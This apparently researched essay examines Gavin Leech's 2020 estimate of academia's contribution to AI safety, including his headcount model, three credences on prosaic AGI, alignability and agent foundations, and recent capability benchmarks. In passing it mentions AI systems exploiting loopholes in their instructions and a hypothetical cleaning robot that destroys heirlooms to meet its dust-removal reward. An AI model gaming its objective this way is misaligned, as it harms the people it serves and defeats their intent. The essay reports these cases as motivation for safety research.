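# Three credences that set the priority of academic AI safety work: prosaic AGI, alignability, and the need for agent foundations

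## What the three credences are and why they matter

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. One branch looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some people work on this at dedicated organisations. Many more study related questions in university departments, such as why an image classifier fails in fog or what goes on inside a neural network, and publish the results as ordinary computer science, often without mentioning AGI. How much this university research helps make AGI safe is an open question, and funding and careers depend on the answer.

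A funder who cares about AGI has to decide separately whether to count on universities and whether to invest in them. If academics will produce plenty of useful work unprompted, the funder can rely on it and spend the money elsewhere, but if their work is useful and scarce, the money should go to them. Students face the same tension. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* notes that a PhD may become more worthwhile as alignment careers in universities get easier, but less worthwhile as academic-style safety research becomes less neglected. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues for universities because publishing gives researchers tight feedback and universities provide the mentoring that a new field needs.

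In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (July 2020), Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academia contributes to AI safety. He was then a PhD student, which he declared as a conflict of interest. He was highly confident that the contribution is notable but had low confidence in his specific numbers. His estimate depends on three credences, or degrees of belief: that scaling current methods leads to AGI, that people can align such an AGI, and that agent foundations, a mathematical line of research, is the only route to real alignment.

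### The neglectedness argument

Leech was responding to a standard reason for working on AI safety, that so few people do. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, gives the fullest statement of this reasoning in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The framework multiplies three quantities to estimate the good that one more person or dollar does. Scale is how much solving the problem would improve the world. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives.

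Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so additional work brings diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours thinks these returns are most likely logarithmic, so each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress. On that assumption, the 101st researcher in a field adds about ten times as much as the 1,001st.

In a 2017 profile of AI safety for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe. He put global spending on that work at $9 million for the year, and spending on speeding up AI at more than 100 times as much. He concluded that the easiest and most useful discoveries had yet to be made. Leech quotes the headcount together with a 2019 spending figure, also from 80,000 Hours, of less than $50 million a year, which includes work on catastrophic biological risks.

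These figures are from 2017 to 2019 and are badly out of date. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) cites an estimate of about 300 people for 2022 and a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100. The 2025 count may be too low because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work across all major AI risks. The estimates use different counting rules, but the number of people has clearly grown more than tenfold since the older figures.

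The argument also has limits unrelated to the date. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as caring too little about future generations. If they have stayed away because nothing can be done, neglect is no reason to work on the problem. *Against neglectedness* also argues that the method ignores how steeply returns diminish, and that it fails for problems where progress does little good until someone combines the results at the end. Alignment may be such a problem, since half a proof that a system is safe could be worth much less than half as much as a complete one.

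In counting who works on a problem, 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by people consciously trying to solve it, from indirect effort, by people working on something adjacent. In its example, few laboratories set out to prevent the causes of ageing, and most progress on it probably comes from general biomedical research, which has far more money. 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure. It adjusts for indirect effort under solvability, since doubling direct effort solves less of a problem when others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

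AI safety figures leave out the people Leech's post is about. Leech quotes a 2018 total of $9.09 million from Seb Farquhar, whose footnote excludes anyone working on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons".

### Leech's argument in four steps

Leech describes *alignment* as the work of assuring that an extremely advanced system acts in ways sufficiently close to human-friendly goals. He distinguishes two categories of work that contribute to it. *Direct safety work* is research that explicitly aims to align AGI. He calls it "EA safety", after effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good. It includes the work of independent researchers, the safety teams at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and institutes such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Perhaps a third of this work takes place at universities,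 and Leech counts that third only as direct to avoid counting it twice. *Academic safety work* is any other university research that helps with aligning AGI, whether or not the researchers have AGI in mind.

Leech begins by arguing that direct safety work is small even compared with a single academic subfield. The lists he consulted contain from dozens to several hundred names, while tens of thousands of academic computer scientists work on AI.

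He next argues that capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, overlaps with short-term safety research, which makes existing systems safe. Robustness is his example. If a little noise reliably breaks a system, its makers have both a safety problem and a product that does not work. Similarly, a household robot rewarded for removing dust may throw out dusty heirlooms and rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside, and nobody will buy it until its makers find a better way to convey what the owner wants. In a comment, Leech passes on Ben Garfinkel's point that this creates a large economic incentive to do some alignment work, because capabilities stall until someone does it. Leech is less sure that this is good news, since methods that are good enough for weak systems may themselves be weak.

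The third step, that short-term safety overlaps with long-term safety, is the controversial one. Leech needs only what he calls the weak form of the "mid-term safety hypothesis", that at least some work on current systems will transfer to AGI alignment. His best example is transparency, which aims to give people more direct access to a trained system's goals and properties. Many academics pursue it for their own reasons, and it is a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised. A very weak form of the hypothesis holds that academic work helps even without technical transfer, by building up the field or persuading sceptics. For example, a published list of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their instructions had helped Leech with sceptical specialists.

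So the fourth step is that AI safety is less neglected than the headcounts suggest. Leech also forecasts that academia may eventually do far more safety work than the specialists.

The argument makes a persuasive case that mainstream work has some relevance to AGI safety, but it needs more support to show how much. If only some capabilities research improves short-term safety, and only some short-term safety work helps with AGI, the overall contribution could be very small. There may even be no contribution, since the part of capabilities research that makes today's products safer could be the part that has no bearing on AGI. Leech concedes that the relevance of mainstream work falls to nearly nothing if short-term and long-term safety are separate classes of problem and work on one hardly affects the other.

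Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied to the post that nearly every problem receives indirect effort, so counting it lowers the rank of AI safety only if AI safety receives more of it than other problems do. Another commenter thought it would be odd to call animal welfare well resourced just because so many academics study animals.

Leech doubts that his result changes the priority of AI safety as a cause, because the field would still be tiny beside the investment in capabilities. The 80,000 Hours scale supports this view. Two points on the scale represent a factor of ten, so if academics contributed as much as the specialists, doubling the total, the neglectedness score would drop by about 0.6 from Wiblin's 8 out of 12. The result can still change where the next grant or career within AI safety should go, and the credences bear on that choice.

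### The credences

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), often written as a percentage. If a forecaster gives rain a credence of 70% on many different days, it should rain on about seven in ten of them. We can check this because everyone can agree afterwards whether it rained. We can't do the same for "the weather will be bad", because one person may mean drizzle and another a storm. If both say 70%, they are giving credences to different claims. A proposition needs to specify an event, a threshold and usually a date before anyone can assign it a credence.

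Defining a question precisely does not make people agree on the answer. 80,000 Hours reports that reviewers of a study by Joe Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. But because they were estimating the same event by the same date, most of this gap is probably disagreement about the future rather than about what the words mean.

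Leech lists the three credences under the heading "Parameters". The first is "your probability of prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that arrives "by just scaling up black-box algorithms". The second concerns "whether it's possible to align prosaic AGI". The third is the reader's probability "that agent foundations is the only way to promote real alignment".

He assigns no values to the three credences. He writes that his models rely on his own priors and that readers should customise them before drawing conclusions. The same list includes the percentage of mainstream work that is relevant to alignment, the reader's forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the reader's opinion of how efficient academia is. He thinks the forecast matters a great deal, because someone who expects AGI very soon should not spend the remaining years advancing an academic career, while even a harsh critic of universities could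 expect them to contribute substantially over a century.

**Prosaic AGI** is AGI that people build by extending and scaling current methods, without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2016, when he argued that alignment researchers should prepare for this case. The credence is the probability that AGI can be built this way. It depends on how much novelty the definition allows, since "just scaling up" is stricter than "no qualitatively new ideas", and on what counts as AGI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) notes that people use the term in many ways, and its own definition would include a system that competes with humans only on the most economically valuable cognitive tasks. Such a system would be easier to build, so this definition warrants a higher credence.

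University researchers in machine learning study existing systems. Their findings about how these systems break and how to inspect them have a good chance of applying to AGI if it is a larger version of similar systems. If AGI is built very differently, today's research may be obsolete, a possibility Wiblin listed among the objections in 2017. However, Leech asks only that the eventual kind of AGI be "not too dissimilar" from current systems, and an AGI that needed one or two new ideas could still meet that condition.

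A kind of system is **alignable** if people could in practice build it so that it reliably acts as they intend, even when it is very capable. Trainers can turn a Labrador into a guide dog that a blind person trusts in traffic. They don't try this with wolves, though not because wolves lack intelligence. Leech phrases this item as a yes-or-no question, "whether it's possible", but someone has to settle what "possible" means before giving it a credence. The claim that some conceivable training method would work is much weaker than the claim that the companies that build AGI will find the method in time and use it.

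Academic safety work is most valuable if aligning prosaic AGI is neither impossible nor easy, and success depends on how much good research people do beforehand. If prosaic AGI cannot be aligned at all, no amount of university research on current systems will solve the problem, and the main use of that research would be to show this early enough for governments and companies to hold back. Extra academic work also adds little if alignment is so easy that developers will manage it in the ordinary course of making products that work.

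The last credence concerns method. **Agent foundations** is research that seeks a principled mathematical theory of reasoning, decision and agency as a basis for alignment, and is most closely associated with the institute MIRI. **Empirical alignment** is research that trains, tests and inspects actual machine learning systems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people rate highly. Someone with a high credence here thinks that aligning AGI requires theory, as reaching the Moon did, whereas masons could build cathedrals by rule of thumb. Leech's wording is ambiguous, because "promote" suggests any help at all while "only way" and "real" suggest a requirement for success. A person could believe that theory is necessary for a full solution and still think that experiments promote one.

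If agent foundations is the only way to align AGI, most academic safety work loses its direct value, since most of it is empirical. Universities may still be useful, though. Leech points out that several models in the style of agent foundations came from academia, and he lists AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of a theoretically optimal learning agent, among academic contributions. A funder with a high credence that agent foundations is the only way would have reason to move money from machine learning groups to theorists, possibly at the same university.

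The three credences cannot be chosen separately. The credence that prosaic AGI can be aligned is conditional on people building prosaic AGI, since the question arises only if they do. Anyone who is sure that agent foundations is the only way must also believe that prosaic AGI can be aligned only with the help of a theory that does not yet exist.

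## How the 2020 model sizes academic safety work

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimates that contribution from the number of academics who work on AI and the fraction of their work that bears on aligning AGI. He then discounts the result, assuming that this work is less effective than direct safety work. The estimate doesn't use any of the three credences. He calculated it in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, so the answer reflects the uncertainty in each guess.

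The model starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists, which Leech describes as a rough estimate. Counts of direct safety researchers at the time were far smaller and varied by source. Leech found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, and knew of 37 among them who worked full time. A review of the 2019 literature by the writer Larks covered about 110 researchers. AI Watch, an online directory, listed 778 people, but many were inactive or worked on other risks.

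### The relevance filter

Most AI research does not help with alignment, so Leech multiplies the headcount by SR, the safety-relevant share of the field:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here N is the headcount and d is the discount; Leech gives neither a symbol. The values in the table are illustrative inputs, not Leech's own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Number of academics working on AI | 90,000 |
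| C | Share of AI work that is on capabilities | 0.8 |
| CS | Share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work | 0.1 |
| S | Share of AI work that is on short-term safety | 0.05 |
| SL | Transfer share: the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps to align AGI | 0.2 |
| d | Discount on academic work relative to direct safety work | 0.8 |

The first product in the formula covers people who work on capabilities but also make systems safer in the process, for example by stopping an image classifier from failing on noisy pictures. The second covers people who deliberately study the safety of current systems. Both products include SL because either kind of work helps with AGI only if it transfers.

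With these inputs, 72,000 of the 90,000 academics work on capabilities. A tenth of their work, equal to 7,200 people, also improves short-term safety, and a fifth of that, or 1,440 people, transfers to AGI. Another 4,500 academics work on short-term safety, and a fifth of their work adds 900. The total is equal to 2,340 researchers, so SR is 0.026, or 2.6% of the field. More than half of the total comes from capabilities research because so many more academics work on it.

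The figure of 2,340 people is a sum of small parts of many people's work rather than a count of individuals, and it includes an average of 2% of each capabilities researcher's work. It is correct only if S excludes everything already in C, since a robustness paper that belonged to both would be counted twice.

Leech then assumes that a unit of this work is 80% less effective than a unit of direct safety work. He set the discount very high for the sake of argument, though several commenters wanted it higher. His reasons include paperwork, pressure to publish quickly and to conform, and the habit of stressing only the positive effects of one's own work. He adds that ordinary academic science may make little progress in a field that has not yet settled its basic concepts. After the discount, the example leaves the equivalent of 2,340 × 0.2 = 468 direct safety researchers.

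That is about four times the 110 researchers in Larks's review and three-fifths of the entries in AI Watch. Both comparisons fit Leech's claim that the academic contribution is at least the same order of magnitude as direct safety work. The same figure is less than half of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count that 80,000 Hours cites, but a fair comparison for 2025 would also need a new count of AI academics.

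### Why Leech calls it a lower bound

Leech left out several things that would raise the total. He counted only one discipline, although he thinks work in social science, decision theory or moral uncertainty could be just as relevant. He also omitted the best-known university centres for AI safety, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, because he treats their work as direct work.

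The model counts only the research academics do themselves. It leaves out training, although universities have many senior people who can train juniors and the specialist organisations have few. One commenter doubted that this supervision is worth much, because most people doing safety research at universities seemed to have advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment. The model also leaves out an average academic's chances to influence policy, hundreds of students and the attitudes of a whole field, and their ability to apply for government-scale funding.

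The 2020 model also leaves out industry. Leech cites an estimate from the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that commercial AI research was about 10% as large as academic research. That estimate counts papers, so it excludes research that companies don't publish. A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics described building further models just to flag abnormal images and check that each scan showed the right body part. He argued that every major company deploying machine learning has a commercial reason to solve such problems.

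The omission matters more now that the most capable models are inside companies. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Leaving out industry understates how much useful work happens outside the specialist organisations, but not what universities do. If academics cannot study the newest systems, their work may transfer less well than Leech supposed.

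These omissions make the estimate cautious, but it isn't a true lower bound, because CS and SL are guesses and the answer is too high if the real shares are smaller. Leech also left out possible harms, though he mentions that academics with short-term interests might crowd out people working on AGI, and that academics might pay too little attention to the dangers of publishing some results. Another commenter objected that most mainstream AI research is either neutral between safety and capabilities or favours capabilities. In the worked example, most of the safety contribution comes from 72,000 people who spend most of their time making AI more powerful. Leech acknowledges that the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work is key and that he doesn't really discuss it.

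### The transfer share

Because SL appears in both products, we can take it outside the brackets:

SR = SL × (C × CS + S)

In the example, the terms in brackets add up to 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. The field therefore does as much short-term safety work as 11,700 full-time academics, and SL determines how much of it counts towards AGI. Doubling SL doubles the result, while doubling CS raises it by 62% and doubling S by 38%, because CS and S each affect only one of the two products.

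| Transfer share (SL), illustrative | Relevant researchers | Equivalents of direct researchers after the discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 117 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 585 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 2,340 | 468 |
| 0.5 | 5,850 | 1,170 |

The result is also proportional to the headcount, but the headcount is a much smaller source of doubt than the transfer share. Leech's low figure of 84,000 academics gives 437 equivalents and his high figure of 103,000 gives 536, whereas even the claim that the transfer share is above zero needs an argument.

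Leech makes that argument using the mid-term safety hypothesis, where "mid-term safety" means research that uses existing systems as a proxy for aligning AGI. The weak form of the hypothesis is that some of this work transfers, which in the formula means only that SL is greater than zero. A transfer share of 1% would satisfy it but yield 23 equivalents, far fewer than the number of direct researchers in 2020.

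The very weak form also counts indirect help, such as building the field or producing AI systems that people can use to align AGI, so it could hold even if SL were zero. The formula has no term for these benefits, so someone who accepts only the very weak form would get zero from the formula but still have a reason to value academic work. One could also defend a strong form, that nobody can align AGI without experiments on current systems. Leech's estimate doesn't require the strong form, which contradicts the view that agent foundations is the only way.

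Leech cites the Stanford Center for AI Safety as proof that short-term and long-term safety overlap, because it worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. This shows that the topics overlap, but findings on a shared topic may still not carry over to a much more capable system. His list of academic contributions is better evidence. It includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behavior, and adversarial training, which prepares a system for inputs designed to make it fail. Alignment researchers took up adversarial training in debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

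A commenter counted nine such contributions over two decades and noted that Leech himself rated two pieces of direct safety work from 2019 above them. Leech replied that the nine were only those he had happened to come across. The list supports a transfer share above zero but isn't enough to determine whether the share is 1% or 20%.

### If short-term and long-term safety are different problems

Leech concedes that work on current systems may hardly affect the long-term problem. In that case, SL is close to zero and the size of academia makes no difference. Applying a discount would then be wrong, since discounts suit work that helps a little. One commenter compared early researchers to the Wright brothers, who couldn't have said much about making a modern jet safe.

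People who work on AI safety fall into two groups. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) distinguishes safety engineers, who have a long history of assuring real-world autonomous systems, from a newer community concerned with AGI and systems smarter than humans. This split is weak evidence that the groups face separate problems, since researchers also divide by training, funding and the journals they read. The example of the dust-removing household robot suggests that the problems overlap, because the makers of an AGI will also need a way to convey what people want. However, a method that works for the robot might fail for the AGI.

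The transfer share probably differs a great deal between research areas, and a single SL averages over those differences. Andrew Critch, who wrote a taxonomy of alignment-relevant research with Krueger, assessed AI research areas one at a time for how much contributing to them might reduce existential risk. Even transparency, Leech's best example of overlap, may contain little that transfers. The radiology commenter believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions has very little value for understanding how models work internally, because most of it aims to make users trust a system.

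An average can also hide a neglected area. As another commenter pointed out, neglecting one area is harmless if work in another can substitute for it, but several areas may each be necessary. In that case, AGI could still be unsafe after academics had done a great deal of work on robustness, because too few people had worked on its goals.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Leech calls his confidence interval for the academic contribution "vast". Its lower end stayed just above zero, even though he tried to be conservative. He warns readers not to trust the spreadsheet's means because the variance is so large.

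The mean can mislead. If transfer shares of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 are equally likely and the other illustrative inputs stay the same, the three answers are 23, 117 and 1,170 equivalents, with a mean of 437. The most optimistic case raises the mean far above the other two. If CS could also be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.3, the answers would range from about 12 to 2,610.

In a later comment replying to critics of his model, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". He thought the model could become extremely useful if somebody replaced the headcount with any proxy for productivity on the real problem. The Centre for Effective Altruism awarded the post fourth place in its monthly forum prize (CEA, 2020). Its judge praised the reasoning and the multiple models, but was unsure what he thought of the tentative conclusions.

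Leech's verdict is fair to the first half of the argument, since academia is so large that even a small relevant fraction could rival the specialists of 2020. But the argument depends on how small that fraction is. With the other illustrative inputs fixed, academics match the 110 researchers in Larks's review only if the transfer share is at least 4.7%, and neither form of the hypothesis gives a figure for that share.

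### How the credences enter

Four of the inputs, N, C, CS and S, describe what academics do today, and the discount describes how effectively they do it. Only the transfer share, SL, depends on what AGI will be like, so the three credences have to act through it. Leech gives no rule for converting them into a value of SL, but SL fairly clearly rises with the credence that AGI will be prosaic and with the credence that people can align it, and falls with the credence that agent foundations is the only way.

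Leech had cited MIRI's work on machine learning as a hedge against prosaic AGI. In a comment under the post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that believing people can feasibly align prosaic AGI is very different from believing that AGI may descend from current techniques. He also distinguished both from the claim that working with machine learning can improve our understanding of alignment. He said MIRI's machine learning agenda assumed some combination of the last two claims but not the first. These beliefs should therefore be kept separate, since a person can doubt that prosaic AGI is alignable and still expect some research on current systems to be useful.

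Averaging over these possibilities gives a single transfer share, which may match none of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 40% of short-term safety work transfers and a 50% chance that none does. SL is then 0.2, as in the worked example, and the expected contribution is again 468 equivalents, although the actual contribution would be either 936 or zero.

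## The probability that scaling current methods reaches AGI

Published estimates of the probability that current methods lead to AGI differ widely, largely because they are answers to differently worded questions. In 2016 Christiano put it at more than 10%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus say 95%, while 76% of respondents in a 2025 survey of AI researchers thought it unlikely.

### Four claims under one name

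The strictest claim is that developers can reach AGI by adding only data and computing power to the algorithms they already have. Leech's phrase "just scaling up black-box algorithms", in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, is close to this claim.

Christiano defines prosaic AGI more loosely, ruling out new ideas about intelligence but allowing further engineering. He expected its builders to find out which known approach works, settle many details of how to design and train powerful models, and gather experimental data.

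The claim that the first AGI will be based on deep learning is broader than the claim that it will be prosaic. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems use it. Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI would exclude an AGI that used deep learning but also depended on some new discovery of equal importance.

The broadest claim is that AGI will descend from current methods, which is roughly how Rob Bensinger worded it in his reply to Leech. A program that used neural networks as parts of a larger logical system could fit this claim even if few people would call it deep learning.

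Each claim includes the narrower ones, so a consistent person's credence can't fall as the claims get broader. For example, someone might give 10% to AGI from scale alone, 40% to AGI without a new idea, 85% to AGI that uses deep learning and 95% to AGI descended from current methods. She could consistently tell one survey that scaling alone probably won't produce AGI and another that AGI will very probably use deep learning.

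The questions also differ in whether they assume that AGI will arrive. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever being built and, once built, a 50% chance of being prosaic, the probability of prosaic AGI is 50% when a question assumes that AGI arrives and 40% when it doesn't.

"Current" also means something different each year. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text. Three came after Christiano wrote in 2016: the transformer, the network design that LLMs use (2017); training on human feedback (2022); and models that work through a problem in writing before they answer (2024). So someone who doubted in 2016 that existing methods would suffice could believe in 2026 that current methods will, without having been wrong in 2016.

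### The published numbers

Christiano's figure of more than 10% was a minimum, since his argument for researching prosaic AGI required only a reasonable chance that people would build it. He saw no convincing argument against the possibility. He also thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

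Christiano supported this with a thought experiment about 1990. He thought that someone made to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the designs that Christiano was calling prosaic in 2016. He thought 20–40% was possible if the person had been asked to guess what prosaic AGI would look like. This suggests that people can sometimes identify the right family of designs decades in advance. However, these are one person's estimates made with hindsight, which tends to make successful ideas look more obvious than they were.

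*AGI Predictions* (2020) asked users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, for separate probabilities that AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, would need one to three more insights on a similar level to deep learning, or would need more than three. The probabilities could add up to less than 100%, which left room for AGI never arriving. One commenter, who thought deep learning was a very big deal, was surprised that so many people expected to need more insights of that size.

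Another commenter asked what people were counting as an insight. He suggested that a successor to backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, would be on the level of deep learning. He ranked a solution to adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a system, below that, and he was unsure about breakthroughs in the automated design of networks. Two users who expected the same future research could therefore have given quite different answers. Users could also see each other's predictions before making their own, so the answers weren't independent.

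Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* By November 2025, 274 people had answered and the community prediction was 95%. An October 2024 copy of the question shows the same median but a mean of 84.8%, so some forecasters must have been far more doubtful. For example, the mean would be 84.8% if 85% of them had answered 95% and the rest had averaged 27%.

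In a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The society ran the survey for a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

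That 76% may be a share of fewer than the full 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people.

| Source | Date | Who answered | Claim | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
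| Christiano | 2016 | One researcher | People will build AGI without qualitatively new ideas | More than 10% |
| *AGI Predictions* | 2020 | LessWrong users | AGI will need no further insight on the level of deep learning | Many expected to need more |
| AAAI | 2025 | Mostly academics | Scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Barnett | 2025 | Metaculus forecasters | The first AGI will be based on deep learning | 95% |

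The date explains little of the gap between AAAI and Metaculus, because the Metaculus figure was 95% both a few months before AAAI published its report in March 2025 and several months after. The wording explains more, since someone who expects one more major discovery within deep learning would agree with both majorities. Press coverage made the contrast look sharper. TechSpot described the AAAI question as one about "adding more computing power and data", although "current AI approaches" could also include new ways of training.

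Estimates also depend on who is sampled. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies betting on them. If so, a survey of mostly academics would overstate the field's scepticism. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI may be more interested in forecasting it.

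Some of the disagreement would probably remain even if everyone answered the same question. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Someone who believes this should hesitate to give deep learning a 95% chance of reaching AGI.

### Capability trends in 2025 and 2026

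These estimates all predate the results of 2026. If current methods were close to their limit, progress should have slowed by now, at least on the abilities researchers can measure.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for that model in September 2026. The best score rose about 16 points in the last year, close to the rate since 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that it had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index shows no sign of a plateau, although nobody knows whether a 16-point gain represents as much extra ability at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

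METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, an increase of about sixtyfold. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with that increase.

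METR then ran out of long enough tasks. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The measurements therefore show rapid growth up to about two working days, but they can't show whether it continued. A system that can do two days of work but not two months would score about the same as one that can do both.

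FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43 between the two tests, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain most of such a large rise. It is less clear whether this ability extends to work that nobody can easily check, since a computer can verify the answer to each of these problems.

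ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when it launched in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

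The foundation uses 62.7% to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models and doesn't claim that it is AGI. The higher score also matters to the question of scaling, because better management of the model's working material closed nearly all of the remaining gap. That looks more like engineering than a new idea about intelligence. If so, the result supports Christiano's claim more than the claim that scale alone is enough.

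### Whether reasoning models count as scaling

The faster growth that Epoch found began shortly before companies released the first *reasoning models*, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The models can also use more test-time compute, the computation done while answering, on harder questions.

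If the recent progress depends on this method, how it should change the credence depends on whether the method is new. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists chain of thought and test-time compute as landmark discoveries, alongside the transformer. Someone who counts them as a new paradigm could argue that scaling the older LLMs was not enough and that researchers had to find something else.

Under Christiano's definition, reasoning models are almost certainly prosaic. He wrote in 2016 that prosaic AGI would most likely be trained by reinforcement learning, which was already an established method. *AGI Predictions* also treated reinforcement learning as an existing method. Its example of AGI without further insights was a later GPT model combined with reinforcement learning and more scale.

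Reasoning models are only weak evidence against the strictest claim. Developers may have added reinforcement learning because it was a cheaper way to improve their models, and more text and larger networks might eventually have produced the same abilities. Since companies have no reason to choose the more expensive method, we may never find out whether scale alone would have worked. A credence in Christiano's version is therefore more useful. His version is also more relevant to academic research, because findings about LLMs can still apply after developers add a new stage of training.

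### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2025 that larger LLMs alone would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Barfield). He has long argued that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting in the physical world. The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI similarly argues that a system can't learn mundane facts from text, because writers leave out what everyone knows. It adds that a system can't learn how to act by passively watching video, because it can't try something and see what happens.

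This argument is strongest for robots, but much of the cognitive work that AGI has to match is done on a computer. Researchers are also already training robots by reinforcement learning over very many trials, in simulation and in the physical world. The same chapter says that embodiment isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and that there is no intrinsic obstacle so far to building robots with human-level abilities.

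Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, emphasises continual learning. Someone who starts a new job is much better at it after a year because the experience has changed her brain. An LLM normally stops changing when its training ends. It can take notes and reread them, but this is like having a new employee every day who starts by reading the previous employee's notes. If the notes get too long or leave out a skill that is hard to put into words, the model can't build on its earlier work. People have developed whole sciences by building on earlier learning, so on this view a system that can't do so would fall well short of AGI.

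The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel had similar concerns. The panel thought current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack the structured memory of events that humans have.

The results of 2026 have weakened the point about planning, at least for tasks of up to a day or two. The evidence on continual learning is mixed. GPT-6 Astra had to learn the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 environment as it went along, and it did far better with help managing its context. This suggests that good notes can replace some learning that would otherwise require changes to the network. But a test environment is much smaller than a job, and Byrnes's argument is about learning that has to accumulate for months or years.

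Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. He has argued for many years for including symbolic methods, which can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises. The AAAI panel agrees that LLMs offer no such guarantee and that their reasoning is only plausible.

However, an LLM that passes a calculation to a calculator or a proof to a proof checker is already partly symbolic. If AGI turns out to be a language model with very good tools, Marcus and Christiano would disagree about much less than their public positions suggest. Marcus could fairly say that deep learning needed help, and Christiano could say that AGI required no qualitatively new idea.

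### How close a new paradigm might be

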